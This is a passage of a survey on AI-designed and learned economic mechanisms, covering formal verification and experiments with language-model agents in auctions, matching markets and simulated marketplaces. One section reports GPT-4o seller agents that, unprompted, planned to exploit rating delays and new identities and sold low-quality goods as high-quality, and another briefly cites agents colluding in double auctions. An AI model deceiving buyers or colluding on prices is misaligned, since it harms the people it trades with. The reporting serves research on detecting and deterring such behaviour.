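Readable code did make this flaw easier to find. The program splits people by headcount but places facilities by weight, so a reader can ask what happens when a person with a large weight crosses the middle. A reader wouldn't get that question from RegretNet-nm's network parameters. But the reader of a program still has to think of the question, and even the people who publish a program can misread it.

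Liu and colleagues seem to have misunderstood one of their evolved functions. They report that it has the same winners as an auction with a reserve price of 0.5 but earns more, because the fixing step derives different prices. But that step calculates prices only from who wins at each bid, so the function must choose different winners from the reserve-price auction at some bids. This mistake doesn't harm the bidders, because the fixing step makes the auction strategyproof whether or not anyone understands the function.

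Facility location has no price to raise, so a comparable repair is harder to design. Liu and colleagues note that a crude repair is usually possible by replacing any rule that breaks a requirement with a default outcome. For facilities, the default could be fixed locations that ignore the reports. Simulation is easier to apply but guarantees less. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) has a language model write hospital policies as code and scores them on simulated providers that respond strategically. A good score doesn't rule out a profitable response that the simulation missed.

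### Generated rules with proofs

By 2026, a language model could supply a proof along with the rule. Researchers had asked since 2010 whether any strategyproof rule for three facilities on a line could keep the total distance within a constant multiple of the optimum. The known guarantees became weaker as the number of people grew. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) report in *Anchoring for Truthfulness* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found such a rule and proved that it works. They posed the questions, checked the proofs and rewrote the material as a paper.

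The rule first picks one person at random and puts a facility at their reported location. It then picks two more people, with the probability of each pair proportional to the product of the two gaps between the three resulting locations. Suppose four people are at 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the rule has picked the person at 0. The pair at 1 and 4 has gaps of 1 and 3, so its weight is 3. The pair at 1 and 7 has a weight of 6, and the pair at 4 and 7 has a weight of 12. Their probabilities are therefore 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

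The total distance is on average at most eight times the optimum. The rule is also strategyproof in expectation, meaning that people cannot shorten their average distance over the rule's random choices by lying, although a lie may help in a particular draw.

The same recipe can place any number of facilities, but Aziz and colleagues show that it becomes manipulable at four. Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, independently devised a similar rule without relying on AI for the main ideas. That rule guarantees a factor of six for three facilities and also fails from four onwards. The programs for three and four facilities would look almost the same, so a reader could easily assume that the guarantee carries over.

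Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, study rules for placing one facility on a network of roads, where people can live anywhere along a road. They gave language models the mathematical framework, and the models developed procedures to search for good rules. A separate program then verified each candidate rule.

Every candidate mixes simple rules, such as "build at person 1's reported location". The set of possible profiles is divided into finitely many regions, and within each region the probability $a_f(x)$ of using simple rule $f$ changes linearly with the reports $x$. A person who lives at $t$ then faces an expected distance of

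$$C(x,t) = \sum_f a_f(x)\, d(f(x), t)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the roads. The rule is strategyproof in expectation if, for every person $i$, every profile $x$ and every misreport $z$,

$$C\big((z, x_{-i}),\, x_i\big) - C(x, x_i) \ \ge\ 0$$

The probabilities are linear within each region and the distances are piecewise linear, so their products are piecewise quadratic. The verifier can therefore cover every profile and every lie by checking finitely many quadratic formulas, each over a bounded region. It uses exact arithmetic, so it doesn't miss small gains because of rounding. It either proves that nobody can gain by lying or returns locations at which somebody can.

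For three people on a circular road, the verifier certified a rule whose expected total distance is at most 1.107 times the optimum. An earlier rule guarantees 1.25. Rogowski and Dziubiński also certified that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than 1.059, so little room for improvement remains. On a network of three equally long roads between two junctions, the certified guarantee is 1.203 and the lower limit is 1.078. A larger search on the circle reached 1.072, but it used ordinary rounded arithmetic and the result is not certified.

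These guarantees cover the rule itself, unlike LLMMech's regret figures, which cover only the tested profiles and lies. But the guarantees apply only to one facility, three people and two particular networks, and they depend on the verifier being free of bugs.

### What proof checkers have confirmed

A general-purpose proof checker reduces this last risk because it checks every step of a proof with a small core program that many mathematicians use. Researchers applied such tools to mechanisms long before language models could design them. *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (2014) introduced a programming language that can verify incentive properties of auctions written in it. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) used the proof assistants EasyCrypt and Coq to verify that a complicated method for turning algorithms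 into mechanisms is Bayesian incentive compatible. People had to build parts of that proof by hand.

Language models now do much of this work. In 2026, two groups independently released libraries called EconCSLib for the proof checker Lean. The one by Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) contains more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas, and experts have reviewed its definitions. Its checked results include the second-price and Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, Myerson's optimal auction, deferred acceptance and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

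For *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) had a language model translate whole research papers into Lean and wrote none of the code himself. The library covers 20 papers completely and four in part, in nearly a million lines of code. Most of the papers are Garg's own, but some are classic papers on matching. At list prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000.

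People designed the mechanisms in both libraries. Checking a generated mechanism would require the same steps, and the hardest one to automate is translating the theorem correctly into a formal statement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Garg reports that the most common problem is a mistranslation, such as a statement that assumes what the proof should have shown. People have reviewed few of the library's translations. A second language model does most of the checking, and it may make the same mistakes as the first.

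Such a mistake could be easy to miss in a formal definition of strategyproofness. If the definition only covered bidders reporting less than their true values, Lean could accept a proof that an auction is strategyproof even though bidders can gain by reporting more.

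## Do AI agents find and use profitable lies?

A profitable lie costs a seller money only if some participant finds it. Researchers have tested learned mechanisms against small trained networks. Nedelec and colleagues' strategic bidder doubled its gain by distorting the bids on which RegretNet trained, and some of Li and colleagues' strategic voters could still exploit a voting rule that had trained against such voters. Each of those networks learned only one task. The experiments described below test general-purpose agents built on language models, but only on mechanisms that people designed, such as first-price auctions and deferred acceptance, so they offer only indirect evidence of how such an agent would do against RegretNet or GemNet.

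### Bidding below value when it pays

A first-price auction is a simple test of whether an agent can find a profitable lie, because a bidder who wins by bidding its true value makes no profit. Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran such auctions with five language models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (September 2026 version). Each model bid against two copies of itself. Every bidder knew its own value, a random amount between $0 and $49, and had instructions to maximise its expected profit. In equilibrium, each bidder bids two thirds of its value.

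The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark on average, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published averages because the original bids are rarely available.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
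| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before it answers, bid below its value in the first-price auction by almost exactly the amount theory prescribes, and bid its value in the second-price auction. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini mostly bid more than the equilibrium amount in the first-price auction. A bidder who makes this error still does much better than one who bids truthfully. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bidder with a value of 0.6 and two rivals who bid the equilibrium amount earns 0.072 on average by bidding 0.4. A bid of 0.51, which is 27.5% too high, earns 0.053, and a truthful bid earns nothing.

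The last two columns cover auctions for an item, such as an oil field, that is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder who overestimates the most tends to win, so anyone who bids their estimate loses money on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Even GPT-5-mini's bids were far from the right ones, although Shah and colleagues collected only about 30 bids from most of the models in these auctions. One possible reason is that finding the right bid requires inferring something about the other bidders' estimates, whereas a simple textbook formula gives the right bid in a first-price auction with private values. Learned auctions also lack such a formula.

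Agents can also respond to details of a rule other than the price. In a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay, GPT-4o bidders placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period if the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% if late bids extended the auction. Human bidders on eBay and early Amazon showed the same difference.

### Misreporting in matching markets

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 (with extended reasoning off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied to five schools, nurseries or employers, each with one place. Every agent knew the rule and everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, type of market and set of preferences.

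Under deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship, where applicants can't gain by lying, nearly all of the agents' reports were truthful. Under the Boston rule, many agents misreported, and they often got a place they preferred to the one they would have got if everyone had been truthful.

The agents did worse under a more complicated rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. In ordinary deferred acceptance, an applicant can hold a place at a school, cause someone else's rejection, and then lose the place. The adjusted rule finds such cases, removes the school from that applicant's list and runs the procedure again. This can give some applicants a better place without harming the others, but it makes some lies profitable. In the two sets of preferences where an agent could gain by lying, 87% of the agents' reports were truthful, compared with 95% under ordinary deferred acceptance,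 and many of the lies backfired.

In earlier experiments with the same preferences, people were truthful about 70% of the time under the adjusted rule and about 55% under the ordinary one. The agents were truthful more often than people under both rules. Unlike people, they were truthful more often under the ordinary rule, which rewards honesty.

Hoshino and colleagues compared outcomes with those of a market in which all five agents were truthful. This doesn't isolate the effect of each lie, because an agent's gain or loss may come partly from the others' lies. To measure regret, they would have had to change one agent's report back to the truth and hold the other four fixed. They also couldn't tell whether the failed lies came from misunderstanding the rule or from too much strategic reasoning.

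Some agents lied even when lying could not help them. Top trading cycles, which lets applicants swap their priorities at different schools, is strategyproof for applicants, but Gemini was truthful only about 70–90% of the time. GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the instructions described a job market than when they described school or nursery admissions, although the preferences and rules were the same.

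The agents sometimes named the mechanism and its optimal strategy, though their instructions mentioned neither. They had presumably learned both from their training data. That knowledge would help little against a newly trained auction network, which nobody has written about. An agent would have to find profitable lies by trial and error or, if it had a copy of the network, by running the kind of search researchers use to measure regret.

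### Lying when truth is best

An agent that doesn't recognise a strategyproof mechanism can harm both itself and the seller. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied second-price auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these models because they still made mistakes, and note that more capable models already bid close to their true values.

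With values from $0 to $49, the four models underbid by between $0.50 and $5.30 on average. Their most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin. That works in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one, where the winner already pays only the rival's lower bid.

Mistakenly bidding below value costs a bidder little. A bidder with a value of $40 and two truthful rivals gains about $8.89 on average by bidding truthfully and $8.50 by bidding $35. But if all three bidders bid $5 below their values, the seller's average revenue falls from $24.50 to about $19.60. Strategyproofness removes the incentive to bid below value, but a revenue forecast also depends on bidders understanding this.

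The economist Shengwu Li introduced a stronger property in 2017. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of departing:

$$\min_{\text{others' actions}} u_i(\text{continue truthfully}) \ \ge\ \max_{\text{others' actions}} u_i(\text{depart})$$

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. For a bidder with a value of 0.8, the worst result of bidding truthfully is to lose and gain nothing. The best result of bidding 0.7 is to win at a price of zero and gain 0.8. Bidding 0.7 is never better against the same rival bids, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

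An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price rises steadily, each bidder chooses when to leave, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival left. When the price is 0.5, a bidder with a value of 0.8 gains nothing by leaving and can't lose by planning to stay until 0.8. Once the price reaches 0.8, staying can't bring a gain. The outcome is the same as in a sealed second-price auction with truthful bids, but the bidder never needs to consider what its rivals might do.

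The clock brought all four models closer to truthful bidding. Gemma's average shortfall fell from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50, while Gemini's fell only from $1.60 to $1.20. A sequential version of deferred acceptance, which asks students yes-or-no questions about single schools, is harder to assess. Claude still answered 8.2% of the questions wrongly, and Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing this figure with errors in complete rankings.

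Better explanations also helped. When the instructions stated that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. These two improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but not after correcting for all 20 prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried. Asking bidders to think about their opponents' behaviour moved bids about $0.76 further from their values. In deferred acceptance, two sentences explaining that a rejection doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere cut the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%.

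The models' written plans did not reliably show which explanations had improved the bids. None of the 600 plans written after the explanation about winning and paying repeated its point, even though the bids improved. When another prompt asked bidders to consider the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids showed no detectable overall improvement.

A learned auction for a single buyer is easy to make obviously strategyproof. If the seller shows the buyer the finished menu, the buyer only has to choose from it and knows what each choice brings. This is harder with several bidders. In GemNet, each bidder's menu depends on the rivals' bids, so the seller can't show everyone their final menu before anyone has bid.

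### Sellers who exploit reputation systems

Sellers can also lie about their products. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online marketplace in which GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers. Only the seller knows a product's quality before the sale. Buyers rate their purchases afterwards, and the ratings become public after a delay.

The platform set the prices, and the sellers had no instructions to cheat. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly, $1 on a low-quality product advertised honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4.

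Before the sellers acted, Lei and colleagues asked them what they planned to do. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating no longer matters. About 63% planned to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. The sellers' behaviour was less extreme than their stated intentions. On average, 46 of 357 sales (about 13%) were fakes.

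Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, set at $8 for a high-quality product. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and a seller who had lied lost the deposit. If buyers challenge a fake backed by the $8 deposit with probability $q$, it earns the seller $6 - 8q$ on average, so cheating earns less than selling a high-quality product honestly once $q$ exceeds a quarter. With deposits available, fakes fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3%. Total seller profit rose from about 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from 776 to 1,485.

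Each condition had only five runs, and the number of fakes varied widely between runs and depended heavily on other details of the simulation. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues let sellers communicate and planted messages about financial pressure, which should have made cheating more tempting. Even without deposits, fakes averaged only 7 to 10 per run. When the messages described a price war, deposits made little difference, with an average of 8.0 fakes with deposits and 9.8 without. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o sellers can discover a profitable deception unprompted, but not good evidence of how often they would use it elsewhere.

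### Bidders that learn to keep prices low

Simple learning programs can weaken competition without language or explicit agreement. In Q-learning, a program estimates how much each action earns, updates its estimates after every round, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Banchio and Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning bidders colluded in repeated first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

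The payment rules may explain this. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, and one is bidding 0.1. In a first-price auction, the other earns 0.8 by bidding 0.2 but only 0.1 by bidding 0.9, so its experience favours bids just above the rival's. In a second-price auction, both bids win at a price of 0.1 and earn 0.9. A bidder therefore loses nothing by bidding high against a low rival, and a high bid also wins when the rival bids more.

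Bidders in a second-price auction can still collude by explicit agreement. Language-model agents may be able to do this too, since they can talk to each other. Lei and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents colluded in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit prices.

It is hard to predict which pattern a network like RegretNet would produce. It charges a fraction of the bidder's reported value, as in a first-price auction, but training adjusts the fraction so that bidders gain little by lying, as in a second-price auction. Low regret wouldn't be enough to predict the pattern, because regret doesn't measure collusion.

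### Designing for players who respond strategically

A designer can also accept that participants will act strategically and choose the mechanism that works best given their responses. Let $x$ stand for the design of the mechanism, $y$ for the participants' strategies and $R$ for the seller's revenue. The designer solves

$$\max_x \ R\big(x, y^*(x)\big) \quad \text{where } y^*(x) \text{ is an equilibrium of the game that } x \text{ creates}$$

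This is a two-level optimisation, because each candidate design requires a separate calculation of how the participants would respond. A small change to the design then affects revenue in two ways:

$$\frac{dR}{dx} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial R}{\partial y}$$

The first term is the effect if strategies stay the same, and the second is the effect of the change in strategies.

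A reserve price in a first-price auction shows why the second term matters. Without a reserve, two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 each bid half their value, and the seller earns 1/3 on average. With a reserve of 0.5, bidders with values above 0.5 raise their bids. A bidder with a value of 0.8 goes from 0.40 to about 0.56, and average revenue rises to 5/12. A seller who assumed that bids would stay the same would instead expect the reserve to eliminate revenue, because none of the original bids exceed 0.5.

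The AI Economist, an early project of this kind, used reinforcement learning to simulate an economy under different tax policies. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) point out in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* that this approach relies on heuristics that imitate human behaviour and does not guarantee that the simulated participants reach an equilibrium. A tax that works well in the simulation could therefore be open to avoidance strategies that the simulated workers never learned.

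Thoma and colleagues replace the simulated participants with a neural network that has already learned to predict the equilibrium of two-player games. A separate design network takes a description of the situation as input and sets payments or taxes, which create such a game. The predicting network then passes gradients back to the design network. The same design network handles games with two to 16 actions per player.

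The method uses correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player can gain more than a small amount, here 0.01, by ignoring the advice. In the coarse version, players decide whether to follow the advice before hearing it. A game can have many such equilibria, so the method always picks the most random one, which changes smoothly as the payments change.

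One task is to write contracts for two workers whose effort the employer can't observe. In Thoma and colleagues' example, a father promises his two children rewards for putting up the Christmas tree. When he comes home, he can see whether the tree is standing, but not who helped. Another task is to tax players who send jobs to shared machines, so that the busiest machine finishes sooner.

### Responses that the solver missed

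The quality of these designs depends on how accurately the responses were predicted. Thoma and colleagues tested this by recomputing the equilibria with a conventional solver, which is slower but much more accurate. In the table, "gain" means a higher average payoff for the employer or a shorter average finishing time. The percentages show how often the design did at least as well as no intervention.

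| Task and type of equilibrium | Gain with predicted responses | Gain with accurate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |
| Scheduling, correlated | 0.339 (88%) | 0.096 (57%) |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated | 0.211 (99%) | 0.050 (84%) |

In the first row, four fifths of the gain disappeared, and almost half the contracts left the employer worse off than if it had offered none. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the design network may have exploited errors in the predictions.

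Suppose a worker's effort costs the worker 2 and brings the employer 5. If the prediction network wrongly predicts that the worker will accept 1.9, training lowers the wage to 1.9, for a predicted profit of 3.1. The real worker refuses, and the employer gets nothing. The error would do no harm at a wage of 2.1, but training moves away from that wage because the lower one appears more profitable. RegretNet has the same weakness when its search for lies is poor. Thoma and colleagues propose to keep training the prediction network on the games that the design network produces, which should correct such errors as they arise.

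*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-level approach to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. One set of networks allocates the items. Each bidder has a small network that turns the bidder's value into a bid, and these bidding networks train until they reach an approximate equilibrium.

The hard part is calculating how that equilibrium moves when the auction changes. An exact calculation needs second derivatives and becomes slow as the number of bidders grows. Ho and colleagues instead add a tiny multiple of the seller's objective to each bidder's own objective, solve the bidders' game again, and infer the gradient from how far the strategies have moved. This simple version is correct only if the bidders influence each other's incentives symmetrically. For other games, they modify the second game to correct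 the error.

All three test auctions had two bidders.

| Auction | Learned pay-your-bid auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, identical value distributions | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
| One item, different value distributions | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| Two items | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

The learned auctions earned 3–4% less than the benchmarks. In the first setting, an ordinary first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 also earns 0.417 in equilibrium, so the method earned slightly less than a known rule.

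The approach is more useful where truthful auctions are at a disadvantage, for example because some bidders can't submit every bid. Ho and colleagues give an example with a single buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer can bid more than 1 only if their value is below 2/3. The seller offers the item for 1/3 if the buyer bids more than 1, and for 2/3 otherwise. This works like a student discount, because a buyer with a high value can't claim the lower price. Average revenue is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the best truthful auction.

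Ho and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm approaches a design that no small change would noticeably improve, though a very different design may be much better. One assumption is that the bidders' game has a single equilibrium that gradient steps reliably find. Real auctions can have several equilibria or none, so in the experiments the algorithm follows a local equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain by a small change in strategy.

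A large change in strategy might still be profitable, because gradient steps can get stuck where small changes make no difference, as in RegretNet's search for misreports. The experiments report revenue and running time but no separate search for better strategies far from the learned ones. The bidders also train in an auction that awards items with softmax probabilities, but the reported revenue is for a version in which the highest score wins outright, and the bidders' strategies may not be an equilibrium of that version.

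Even an exact equilibrium would not guarantee the forecast revenue, because bidders might not play it. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, GPT-5-mini played the equilibrium almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mostly bid too much, which would have earned the seller more than the forecast. Less competitive bidders, such as Q-learners that collude, would earn the seller less than the forecast. A seller could check for both problems by freezing the finished auction and letting several kinds of new bidders learn to play it from different starting points, as Li and colleagues did with strategic voters.
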